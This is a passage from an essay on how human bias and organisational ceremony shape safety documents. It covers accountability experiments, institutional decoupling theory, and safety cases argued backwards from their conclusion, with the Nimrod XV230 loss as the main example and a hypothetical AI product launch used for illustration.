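A second experiment, with 60 students, varied whether advisers would have to explain their choice to the client in person. All the advisers had already made a provisional choice when they requested evidence. Those with a binding choice requested 2.13 more supporting than opposing items if they expected to meet the client. If they did not, they requested 1.20 more opposing than supporting items, although this reversal narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each group had only 15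 people, but the results suggest that responsibility for somebody else made these advisers careful, while expecting to defend themselves made them look for evidence that supported their choice.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 students about four political questions, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others knew from the start that they would have to justify their views to another student, whose politics were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half the students wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

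The researchers scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, and a 3 meant she recognised competing considerations but did not relate them to each other.

| Whom the student expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
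| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to answer to someone whose views they did not know made students more self-critical if they had not yet taken a position, but if they had, it made their thinking simpler than that of students who answered to nobody. The differences are consistent but modest, and even the best group averaged well below 3.

Students who knew the other person's views and had not yet taken a position moved towards those views. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, they averaged 5.49 when answering to a liberal and 4.37 when answering to a conservative, compared with 4.80 among students who answered to nobody. Most students were liberal, so a conservative usually disagreed with them. The thoughts of students answering to a conservative were as mixed as those of students facing an unknown audience. A known sceptic may therefore be a somewhat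 useful reviewer, although writers may also concede points just to please her.

Tetlock and colleagues told every accountable student in advance that they would have to explain themselves, so their experiment does not show what happens when people learn this late. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes an earlier study by Tetlock, based on a murder trial, in which accountability helped only those who knew about it before they saw the evidence. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock called the helpful condition "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", and added that people must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. The US National Academies say that accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously, but can also make them defensive and keep them investing in a failing course.

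Accountability may reduce distortion less among professional reviewers than among students. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* (2000), auditors distorted information in favour of the option they preferred less than salespeople did, but still substantially. Having to answer for their decisions, much as they would to a supervisor, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople and not at all among auditors.

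### When the writing begins

If these results carry over to companies, a safety document is more likely to be self-critical when its writers begin before anyone has committed to an answer. An analyst who starts in February, with no launch date set and without knowing what her reviewers think, has reason to anticipate every objection. If she starts in April, after the company has announced a May launch, she is anticipating objections to a decision already made, and her job is to rebut them. She may work equally hard in both cases, and the April document may even look more thorough because it contains more supporting evidence.

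Starting the analysis early does not help much if the analyst already knows what her superiors want. If she has heard by February that the product director favours a full launch, she knows the view of someone she answers to, and may begin to adopt it before she has read any test results.

Writers may also become committed to a position very easily. Tetlock's students only marked a few scales that their discussion partner would see. By that standard, an analyst who circulates a first draft rating the risk as "low" has taken a position and has to reconcile every later test result with it. Writing up the evidence first and leaving the rating blank would be safer. DeKay describes an experiment in which distortion disappeared when people considered the possible features of the options, and the levels each could take, before the choice began. A safety team could similarly agree what failure rates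 of 2 per cent and 5 per cent would each mean before anyone knows the test result.

A safety document written after a company has committed to a decision can still be honest. The analyst may not share that commitment, particularly if she comes from another team and nobody will blame her for a delay. The dates give a reader some reason for suspicion, but they don't show how she reasoned.

### Slanted reading and deliberate selection

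A writer who distorts the evidence believes what she writes. If a filter failed in 3 of 50 trials, she reports the failures but discounts them because she thinks the three prompts were unrealistic. A writer who deliberately selects evidence leaves the failures out, knowing that they matter.

People can also search for evidence fairly and then report it selectively. Jonas and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which people played travel agents or friends giving advice. Both groups looked for information more evenly than people choosing for themselves. The friends then passed on a balanced selection, but the travel agents passed on more of the information that supported their recommendation.

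An outsider can catch deliberate selection by comparing the tests a company ran with those it reported. Full disclosure does not correct a biased reading of the results, because the document leaves nothing out. Someone with no preferred option has to reread the results. Managers who have convinced themselves that a weakness isn't there will also see nothing to fix, whereas managers who knowingly hide one from the public can still quietly fix it.

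A person's job can be enough to bias their honest reading of evidence. DeKay cites an experiment that assigned people to act as prosecutor or defence counsel and rewarded them for predicting the verdict correctly. Despite this incentive, their role still affected how they read the evidence and what verdict they expected. People also have trouble remembering what they thought before they changed their minds. According to Simon and colleagues, participants in an earlier version of the libel experiment had difficulty recalling, after the verdict, how they had first rated the arguments. An analyst's note from the day a test result came in is therefore better evidence of how she first read it than her memory six months later.

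### From the laboratory to a company

Most of these experiments used students, imaginary purchases and sessions of under an hour, so nobody could lose a job or cause an accident. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but in experiments rewards for accuracy have not removed the distortion, and experience does not reliably remove it. A release carried by Newswise reports that real prospective jurors showed more bias than students on nearly every measure, perhaps because they held stronger beliefs about the law. According to DeKay, doctors choosing between two diagnoses underrated the evidence for the less likely one but hardly overrated the evidence for the favourite. Studies of doctors have also not found the usual advantage for the option that early information favoured.

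The experiments also treat each item as independent, which is often wrong in engineering. If a supplier's first test report is careless, a sensible assessor will trust the second one less. DeKay points out that letting early impressions influence later ones can work quite well when the early information is sound and good features tend to occur together. Some of what looks like distortion in a real assessment may therefore be reasonable inference.

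Companies also decide in groups, whose members may prefer different options. When researchers gave group members conflicting initial preferences, distortion stayed low as long as they disagreed. Once they reached a consensus, new information quickly made them more biased and more confident. A launch team is thus most likely to misread test results that arrive after its members have agreed.

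## Why organisations write justifications they did not decide by

A manager who has no favourite option and reads evidence without bias may still order a safety report that has no bearing on her decision. Her insurer may want one, or her firm might look careless without one because every comparable firm has one. A ceremonial justification is analysis that an organisation produces because outsiders expect it of a responsible organisation, not because the decision depends on it. *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), gives the best-known explanation of why organisations do this.

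### From expectation to decoupling

Meyer and Rowan start from the firm ideas that people in modern societies have about what a properly run hospital, school or company should have, such as qualified staff, a personnel department and a safety programme. The law, professional training, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence each enforce some of these ideas. Meyer and Rowan call the ideas myths because people accept the procedures as proper without checking what difference they make to the work, though a myth in this sense may well be true.

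An organisation that adopts the expected procedures gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as sound and do not question its conduct. This helps it attract money, customers and staff, whether or not the procedures improve the work. An organisation without them may look negligent and face higher insurance premiums or lawsuits. Economic forecasting is the closest parallel to a safety report among Meyer and Rowan's examples. They write that econometric analyses help a firm win support for its plans, "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, managers can use the same analyses to show they acted prudently. A safety document can likewise help a firm get approval for a plant and defend itself after an accident.

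But general procedures often fit particular work badly. A standard medical treatment may make little sense for a given patient, and a bus company may have to serve a route with hardly any passengers. Different outsiders may also expect incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to comply, but it would lose support. It could admit that its procedures don't suit the work, or promise to reform them, but either way it would concede that its present arrangements are unsound.

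Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations avoid these problems by decoupling their formal procedures from actual practice. The procedures stay in force on paper, while staff do what the work seems to require and settle conflicts informally.

The gap is easier to maintain if nobody looks at it closely, so these organisations keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a formality. They delegate to professionals and trust them to do the job properly. They also define goals that are easy to meet. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by taking credentials at face value, because this gives them a more stable and certain relationship with the organisation than inspection would.

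Suppose an insurer requires a chemical plant to submit a yearly risk assessment on a form designed for warehouses, which has no good place to report slow corrosion. The plant's engineers complete the form in an afternoon, then decide what to repair using their own list of faults. Their decisions may be well informed even though the form had no effect on them. Another plant could submit an identical form and have no such list. A ceremonial document is therefore poor evidence that a plant is either safe or unsafe.

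### Where outsiders cannot judge the result

Meyer and Rowan expected some organisations to behave like this more than others, and placed them on a scale. At one end are producers that succeed mainly by being efficient, because customers can easily evaluate their output. At the other end are organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise and which depend more on outsiders' confidence. Carmakers are in between, since customers and governments can inspect each car.

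Protection against rare disasters probably belongs near the schools' end. If one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the first has about a 98 per cent chance of going 20 years without one, and the second about 99.8 per cent. An insurer who looks only at accident records will rarely be able to tell them apart, although one is ten times as dangerous. The insurer has to rely on something else, and it can easily check whether a plant has the expected documents.

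Organisations also have more reason to produce such documents when they depend heavily on the people who want them. Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, describe the symbolic fronts that organisations present to stakeholders, who control resources the organisation needs and look for visible signs of efficiency. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, report that the psychologist Gerald Salancik compared American firms' dependence on federal contracts with their visible commitment to equal employment opportunity. The more dependent firms did more to signal compliance, by creating formal positions and documenting their programmes. This is some evidence that dependence encourages symbolic compliance, but firms with more to lose might also have complied more in practice.

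### Information as a sign of competence

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation wants certain procedures. Martha Feldman and James March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, asked why the people inside it collect so much information they never use. If information served only to improve choices, managers would gather it before deciding, use what was relevant, and request more only after using what they had. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a post about the article on the management blog Eight to Late, describes how managers instead ignore relevant information and collect irrelevant information. In Feldman and March's words, "They ask for reports and do not read them." Sometimes they act before the information they requested arrives.

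Some of this has ordinary causes. People can absorb only so much information, and the department that gathers data is often not the one that uses it. Organisations also collect a lot of information for monitoring, and this information matters to a decision only if something goes wrong.

Managers also expect that many of their decisions will turn out to have been wrong, and that others will then judge them with hindsight and ask what they knew at the time. Suppose a manager commissions ten studies, and an accident happens for a reason that an eleventh would have covered. Her critics will ask why she didn't commission the eleventh. If there is no accident, hardly anyone will ask why she paid for the ten. It is therefore safer for her to order too much analysis than too little, even if she has no time to read it.

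Feldman and March's main explanation is that gathering information signals competence in societies that value rational choice. A manager who consults many reports appears to decide carefully. Eight to Late adds that more information makes a decision more credible, if it is presented attractively. On this account, a 300-page safety report could reassure a board more than a 30-page one containing the same relevant tests.

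People also learn to discount information from anyone with an interest in the outcome. Feldman and March point out that if several parties are slanting their reports, a decision maker would be unwise to treat any report as innocent. So a manager may sensibly ignore a safety report if she knows that the project team wrote it to win her approval, and she may learn more from ten minutes with an engineer she trusts. The team still has to write the report, because she would look reckless if she approved the project without one.

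Their article is an argument about behaviour that many people in organisations will recognise, and it does not measure how common that behaviour is.

### Decisions that do something other than choose

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, questioned whether the main purpose of a decision is always to make a choice. In *Deciding for Responsibility and Legitimation* (1990), he argued that decisions can also mobilise people to act, assign responsibility and make an organisation look legitimate.

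These purposes call for different kinds of document. Somebody who wants to choose well should consider several options and look hard for the drawbacks of each. But a thorough comparison spreads doubt, so somebody who wants to get 200 people to work on a project may do better to present one option and its advantages. Brunsson had argued earlier that procedures that look irrational for choosing can be quite rational for getting things done. A one-sided document may therefore come from an effort to build commitment rather than from biased judgement.

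Helping people commit to a decision is a weaker excuse for post-hoc justification in safety work than elsewhere. The people who carry out a dangerous project are often best placed to notice a fault, and they need some doubt to look for one. A document that helps a sales team commit to a new product could do harm if the maintenance crew also believed it.

A written justification can also spread responsibility for a decision. In the earlier example of an AI company's launch, the product director might ask the heads of security, law and safety to sign a joint assessment after she has settled on a full launch. If the launch goes badly, she can say that four people approved it. The signatures might still affect the outcome, because a head of security who has to sign may insist on a change that he would otherwise only have mentioned.

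Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy one group with what it says and another with what it does. Under decoupling, words and actions can vary independently. In what Brunsson calls hypocrisy, they compensate for each other, so a strong public statement about safety makes it easier to act less safely, because it has already partly satisfied the people who care about safety. If he is right, an impressive safety document could make an organisation act less safely, which is worse than having no effect.

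### What managers commission analysis for

Ann Langley, a management researcher, studied how three organisations used formal analysis in strategic decisions. In her first account of the research, in 1989, she sorted the purposes of analysis into four groups and related them to who requested, carried out and received the analysis. The table applies her groups to invented requests in the launch example.

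| Purpose | What the product director might request | Could the result change the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A test of the misuse filters, because she doesn't know whether they work | Yes |
| Communication | A report to persuade the finance chief, who wants a staged launch | Yes, if he finds a serious flaw in it |
| Direction and control | A readiness review, so that engineers fix known faults by April | It could change the safeguards or the date |
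| Symbolic | A risk assessment to show customers that the company is careful | Probably not |

Only the first request comes from someone who wants to learn something, but the second and third could also affect what happens. The finance chief may still be undecided when he reads a report written to persuade him, as were some of the executives in Nutt's study. If the director expects him to check the figures, she has a reason to get them right. One analysis can also serve several purposes. The filter test might tell the director something she didn't know and then go into the customer brochure.

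Langley's *Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (1991) found reason and politics inextricably linked, contrary to the common view that extensive analysis shows an organisation has chosen reason over politics. It suggests that a greater need for social interaction may create a greater need for analysis. People who have to convince one another write things down. In Langley's later MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, she reported that conflict and uncertainty in her data seemed to make people produce more analysis, sometimes with limited effect on the decision.

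Langley acknowledged that this last claim was controversial, because other researchers thought formal analysis was better suited to situations with little conflict or uncertainty. A study of three organisations cannot settle the disagreement, but both sides could be right if people write most analysis when it is least able to resolve the question. A thick file would then be a sign that people had disagreed, but the reader would still have to find out whether the analysis had persuaded anyone.

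Analysis can also take the place of a decision. Langley opens the article with the businessman Ross Perot's complaint that people at General Motors who saw a snake would hire a consultant on snakes, then form a committee and talk for a couple of years. The snake, he said, would most likely still be crawling around the factory floor. A safety study can likewise let managers put off an expensive repair without refusing it.

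### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

In the examples so far, the organisation could have followed its own procedures if it had tried harder. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans that no amount of effort would have made workable, which he called fantasy documents. They included plans to evacuate American cities before a nuclear war and to clean up very large oil spills at sea.

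Nobody had ever done these things successfully, so the planners could not estimate from experience what would work. Clarke found that they instead compared the event to something more familiar. For example, if planners assume that evacuating a city before a nuclear attack is like evacuating a coast before a hurricane, they can use traffic figures from hurricanes. The resulting plan looks technical and detailed, but it depends entirely on an untested comparison. Its main use is to persuade the public or a regulator that experts have the danger under control, so that the activity can continue.

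The *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil companies had a response plan, but the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service and had to be loaded first. That was ordinary decoupling, and a better-run company could have kept the barge ready. But even a prompt response could not have recovered most of so large a spill with the equipment of the time. An inspector who checked the barge would have found that it wasn't ready, but not that the equipment was inadequate for a spill that size.

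The planners need not be lying, since they may believe in the comparison or think that a poor plan is better than none. Often they will be right, because practising for a small spill can help in a larger one. Not every plan for an unprecedented event is a fantasy; if it were, nobody could responsibly do anything new. But a plan is suspicious if its writers cannot name an exercise or past event of comparable size in which the main steps worked.

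### Safety work and safe work

Safety professionals have made a similar criticism of their own field. In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) distinguish between what organisations do in the name of safety and whether it makes people less likely to get hurt. They divide safety work into four kinds. Physical safety work changes the workplace directly, for instance by fitting a guard to a machine. Administrative work keeps the safety system running. Social work expresses and maintains the belief that safety matters. Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organisation meets its obligations.

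Only the first kind acts on the hazard directly. An audit of whether staff filled in last month's forms is safety work, but it protects a welder only if someone changes the welder's job because of it. Rae and Provan do not dismiss the other three kinds, since an organisation that cannot satisfy its regulator may have to close, and workers may need to see that managers care. They object that people assume these activities also reduce accidents and seldom check whether they do.

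Someone deciding which safety tasks to cut will find it more useful to ask whether a particular task changes the conditions in which people work, and through which steps, than to apply Meyer and Rowan's theory. That question is hard to answer because accidents are so rare that a useful task may show no measurable effect for years. A firm that dropped every procedure without proven benefits would probably drop some that had been preventing accidents.

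### Why better judgement would not help

Distortion and ceremony can produce the same document for different reasons. A biased analyst rates the misuse filters too highly because she wants the full launch to be the right choice. Correcting her bias would change the document. An analyst who writes a ceremonial report may already understand the filters well, and improving her judgement would not affect the decision because nobody was going to act on it. To fix that problem, the organisation would have to give the report a role in the decision, or outsiders would have to stop rewarding companies for merely having one.

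Nobody has to be deceived, either. The engineers who complete the insurer's form, their manager and the insurer's clerk who files it may all know that it changes nothing. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence people display in such arrangements as "in no way fraudulent". They think it may even be the best way to get staff to do good work, because people who are committed to the organisation will sort out practical problems behind the scenes. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall.

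Tolbert and Zucker argue that Meyer and Rowan's theory does not explain why a procedure continues to impress anyone if everyone knows it has no effect. They also see a contradiction in how Meyer and Rowan use the word "institutionalised". A procedure is supposed to be institutionalised when people take for granted that it is necessary and effective, but people who believed that would follow the procedure and would not privately regard it as a show for outsiders.

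Organisations may write justifications they did not decide by for several reasons. Insiders may know that the document did not guide the decision, while a judge or a customer does not. Everyone may doubt the document but assume that others believe it. The document may also have consequences that do not depend on belief, as when an insurer refuses to pay without it. Finally, a missing document can be informative even if a completed one isn't, because a company that cannot fill in a simple form is probably badly run.

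The answer matters because a justification mainly harms people who mistake it for an assessment. If only insiders know that a report is ceremonial, the public may still make that mistake.

### When people start to take the procedure seriously

A procedure that an organisation adopts for show may later be taken seriously. Tolbert and Zucker describe how new practices become permanent. At first, a few organisations adopt a practice to solve a particular problem. It spreads as others come to agree that it is valuable, often encouraged by people with a stake in it, such as consultants or a new profession. Finally, it outlasts the people who introduced it, and newcomers who don't know its origins treat it as how things are done. An engineer hired five years after a company began writing safety cases to please a customer may assume that managers read them, and protest when they don't. The safety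 reports that AI companies publish could come to influence decisions in this way.

Critics can also use an organisation's procedures against it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators required nuclear plants to have emergency plans for the surrounding area. The Long Island Lighting Company needed one for its new plant at Shoreham, not far from New York City. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in any plan. The company wrote its own, in which its employees would direct traffic. Clarke treats that plan as another fantasy document. But the requirement gave opponents a specific claim to attack, and the finished plant never operated commercially.

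Shoreham's opponents included a county and a state government, which had their own experts and, unlike most critics, the power to withhold cooperation. Organisations may also drop a ceremonial procedure before staff have had time to start taking it seriously. Tolbert and Zucker note that when a practice has no demonstrable results, organisations are likely to abandon it for a newer one with the same stated purpose.

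### What would count against the theory

The theory could be stretched to fit any evidence. A short safety document could be a token gesture and a long one an elaborate show. Ignoring the findings counts as decoupling, and if managers make a small change, a determined sceptic can call it part of the performance. Someone who reasons this way has assumed from the start that the document is ceremonial.

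Meyer and Rowan made testable predictions. They expected organisations to adopt fashionable structures even without evidence that the structures work, and they expected the organisations that did so to survive longer. They also proposed an experiment to see whether banks would lend more to firms whose plans included econometric projections, and whether the difference would be larger in societies where such projections are more established. Researchers could run a similar test by giving insurers two descriptions of a plant that differ only in whether it has a safety case. If the insurers offered the same terms for both, the safety case would not be giving the company the legitimacy that is supposed to explain why the company wrote it.

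Insurers might have good reason to think safety cases reduce accidents, so a lower premium would not prove that safety cases are ceremonial. Companies could copy one another for the same reason. Tolbert and Zucker point to economists' models in which people who are unsure what works treat others' choices as evidence. The more organisations adopt a practice, the more sensible it seems to adopt it, and the less weight each gives its own judgement. A useless procedure can spread widely in this way even if every organisation that adopts it hopes for a real improvement.

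In 1994, Tolbert and Zucker found little agreement among researchers on how to measure the theory's concepts. They concluded that nobody knew whether organisations regularly decouple their formal structures from their work, or whether the support these structures bring in exceeds the cost of creating them. The theory gives a plausible reason for an organisation to write a safety document that it does not use. Showing that an organisation did so in a particular case requires evidence of how it made the decision the document justifies.

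## How a safety case comes to be written from its conclusion backwards

An engineer who follows the usual method for building a safety case writes its conclusion first. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, set out this six-step method in the 1990s, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) still includes it. The engineer states a claim and defines its terms. She then chooses a strategy for supporting it, spells out what the strategy assumes, and divides the claim into smaller ones. She repeats this with each smaller claim until she can point directly to evidence for it.

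In the insulin pump example, she works down to the claim about low blood sugar, looks for evidence to support it and finds the bench test of the dose limit. She can complete all six steps without asking what would make the claim false. For instance, the pump might lose its record of the last dose whenever somebody changes the battery, and the bench test would not reveal that.

Safety arguments are mostly inductive, as Hawkins points out, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without proving it. How much more probable depends partly on how the engineer found the evidence, so starting from the conclusion can weaken the argument. Mathematicians also state a theorem before they look for a proof, but this does no harm because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how much its author wanted the result.

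Suppose a test has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if a claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. One favourable result is then 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But suppose the engineer has five independent tests available, runs them until one is favourable, and cites only that one. She will almost always find a favourable result if the claim is true, but also 67 per cent of the time if it is false. The result she cites is now only about 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, although it looks the same in the diagram. Kelly's method neither prescribes this kind of search nor rules it out.

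The usual notation for safety cases doesn't prompt the engineer to look for problems. Hawkins traces all such notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which a claim would fail. A defeater, in safety engineering, is a specific reason to doubt a claim, which somebody must answer before accepting the claim. Hawkins's key to the notation has symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence, but none for rebuttals. Researchers have proposed extensions that add counter-arguments, but an engineer can complete a diagram in the basic notation without recording any doubts.

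### Bias, lateness and paperwork

Hawkins believes in safety cases but thinks engineers use many more of them badly than well. He lists three failings. The first is confirmation bias, which he defines as seeking evidence for a conclusion fixed in advance while tending to ignore evidence against it. The second is after-the-fact assurance, in which engineers build a system before arguing that it is safe, so the argument can no longer shape the design. The third is the paperwork exercise, in which people aim only to produce a document, usually because a rule requires it.

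These failings make one another more likely. A team that only needs a document has no reason to start while the design can still change. By the time the team starts, the company has spent most of its money and everyone hopes to hear that the system is safe.

Kelly described a common result in a 2008 article, which Britain's Military Aviation Authority summarises in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Suppose the pump's makers discover the battery fault after finalising the design. They could redesign the pump, which would be expensive, or restrict how patients use it, which would make it harder to sell. Or they could write what Kelly calls an apologetic safety case, arguing that the pump loses its dose record but that this is acceptable because patients usually remember their last dose. If the engineers had found the fault in the first month, they could have fixed it by changing a circuit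 diagram.

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases for decades, and its inspectors still encounter these problems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of common faults. One is that companies make a decision and only afterwards argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This defeats the purpose of the argument, because showing that no better option was practicable requires comparing the options before choosing one. Another is that writers assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, then treat this as a fact in later sections.

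The regulator also complains of a "good news culture", in which writers play down difficulties or put them off to a future work plan with no firm dates. When they rely on expert judgement, it usually supports the claim, but the regulator remarks that an expert should sometimes conclude that the plant needs improvement. The list comes from real inspections, but it doesn't show how common each fault is.

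### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire while flying over Afghanistan, and all 14 servicemen on board died. Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He told a nuclear industry audience in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the crew could not have reached the fire.

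A training firm reprints the review's summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. According to Haddon-Cave, fuel most probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and collected in a bay of the aircraft, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The aircraft's manufacturers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added another hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

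Three organisations worked on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Nimrod review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, while the work was under way.

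Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore saw the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fleet has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire, it still has a 40 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrod's refuelling equipment also dated only from about 1989, so the fleet had flown with the full combination of hazards for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began. At the same 3 per cent risk, a fleet has a 69 per cent chance of going 12 years without such a loss.

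The Military Aviation Authority's manual mentions three earlier losses of Nimrods. In one, the crew had to ditch after equipment failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire they couldn't put out.

A long record can still be a legitimate argument. A presenter of the podcast The Safety of Work explains that a safety case may in principle argue that an earlier system was safe and that nothing major has changed since. If the Nimrod safety case had openly relied on this argument, a reviewer could have asked about the changes of 1979 and 1989. Its writers drew their confidence from the flying record, but they produced a hazard-by-hazard analysis instead, and nobody had to defend the record.

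The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several specific errors in the safety case that concerned the part of the aircraft where the fire started.

| What the writers of the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and suppressing fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
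| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

Aircrew could have corrected the statement about the duct, and mechanics could have corrected the leak rate. But according to the manual, operators at the Nimrod's base at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

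All four errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. Careless writers with no preferred conclusion should also make some errors that exaggerate the danger, so this pattern suggests that these writers had assumed the aircraft was safe. But investigators were looking for errors that could explain why the writers missed the fire risk, and had less reason to record a hazard that the writers had exaggerated. The four errors therefore can't show how biased the whole safety case was towards finding the aircraft safe.

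### How three organisations approved it

BAE finished its work with 40 per cent of the hazards still "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, BAE gave only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE representatives at handover meetings in 2004 gave the other two organisations the impression that BAE had finished the task properly. He concluded that the representatives deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. BAE knew how much it had left undone, so this was deliberate selection of evidence rather than a biased reading of it. Still, someone who is sure that an aircraft is safe may find it easier to leave a hazard open and say nothing.

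The ministry's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work without adequate supervision. The team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. It then classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave wrote that the team "outsourced its thinking" and called it complacent.

QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check, but it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Three organisations supported the safety case on paper, but two of them were relying on the third, so an outsider counting signatures would have badly overestimated how much checking had been done.

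Nobody changed their mind in response to new evidence, either. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

He attributed the failure partly to individuals, several of whom he criticised by the posts they held, and partly to upheaval in the ministry. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and he found that business targets had displaced safety as a priority. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that its writers would have identified the fire risks if they had used proper skill and care. He believed the ministry would then have dealt with the risks and XV230 would not have been lost.

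The last part of this conclusion holds only if the ministry would have spent money to act on a finding at a time of cuts. That seems likely for a fire hazard that could destroy an aircraft, and the ministry had options short of grounding the fleet, such as having crews switch off the hot-air system in flight. The safety case came decades too late to influence the original design, but it could still have informed decisions about repairs and how crews flew the aircraft.

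The RAF had other aircraft in the same position. The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004) describes its approach as "capturing and formalising the implicit safety cases" for two versions of the Tornado. The team responsible openly assumed that a safety argument had already existed in April 2003 and wrote it down, while requiring explicit safety cases for later changes. An organisation that introduces safety cases when it already has aircraft in service has to write some of them late. But a team that assumes a safety argument exists is unlikely to discover, while writing it down, that there isn't one.

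Haddon-Cave described the work on the Nimrod as "archaeological", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for gaps in its safety. He thought this was common in safety cases for old aircraft, and that such cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants.

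### Whether the format is to blame

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames the format of safety cases for biasing the people who write them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for "an argument for why the system is safe", so a document that concluded the system was dangerous would not count as one. People who set out to write such an argument have to presume its conclusion, and she argues that this leads them to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence that contradicts it.

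Hawkins, by contrast, treats the top claim as open to question, and his method has the writers challenge it at every stage. Both positions could be right if engineers can use the format for open inquiry but rarely do so when their employer needs approval.

In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a safety case also biases the regulator, who adopts the mindset of its writers instead of acting as their adversary. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, in that case, the bias does not badly affect the designated engineering representatives in civil aviation. These engineers approve designs on behalf of the American regulator and often work for the manufacturer, so they should be at least as vulnerable.

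Ladkin's question depends on the representatives being unbiased, which would need evidence of its own. Their job is also different, because they mostly check whether a design meets detailed rules, whereas the reader of a safety case has to judge whether a whole argument is convincing. If the representatives do resist the bias better, that might support Leveson's objection to the format.

Ladkin explained his doubts two days later in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another discussion on the same list. He wrote that confirmation bias originally meant something more specific than its critics had in mind. In the original sense, a person believes something, acts as if it were true, experiences the world accordingly and ends up believing it more strongly. A man who thinks his neighbour is unfriendly may be cold towards her, get a cold reply and feel he was right. Ladkin was unsure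 how much of this applied to system safety, but was convinced it was much less than people had suggested.

He has a point, because an engineer's trust in a fuel coupling does not make it leak less. But the Nimrod fits his definition quite well. The air force kept flying the aircraft because people believed it was safe, and each uneventful landing strengthened that belief.

This dispute is partly about words, since Hawkins means one-sided searching and Ladkin means a belief that reinforces itself through action. An engineer could avoid both and still misjudge the evidence. In the laptop experiment by Chaxel and colleagues, undecided people did this after choosing a fairly balanced set of comments. If safety engineers do the same, requiring them to cite some unfavourable tests would not help much.

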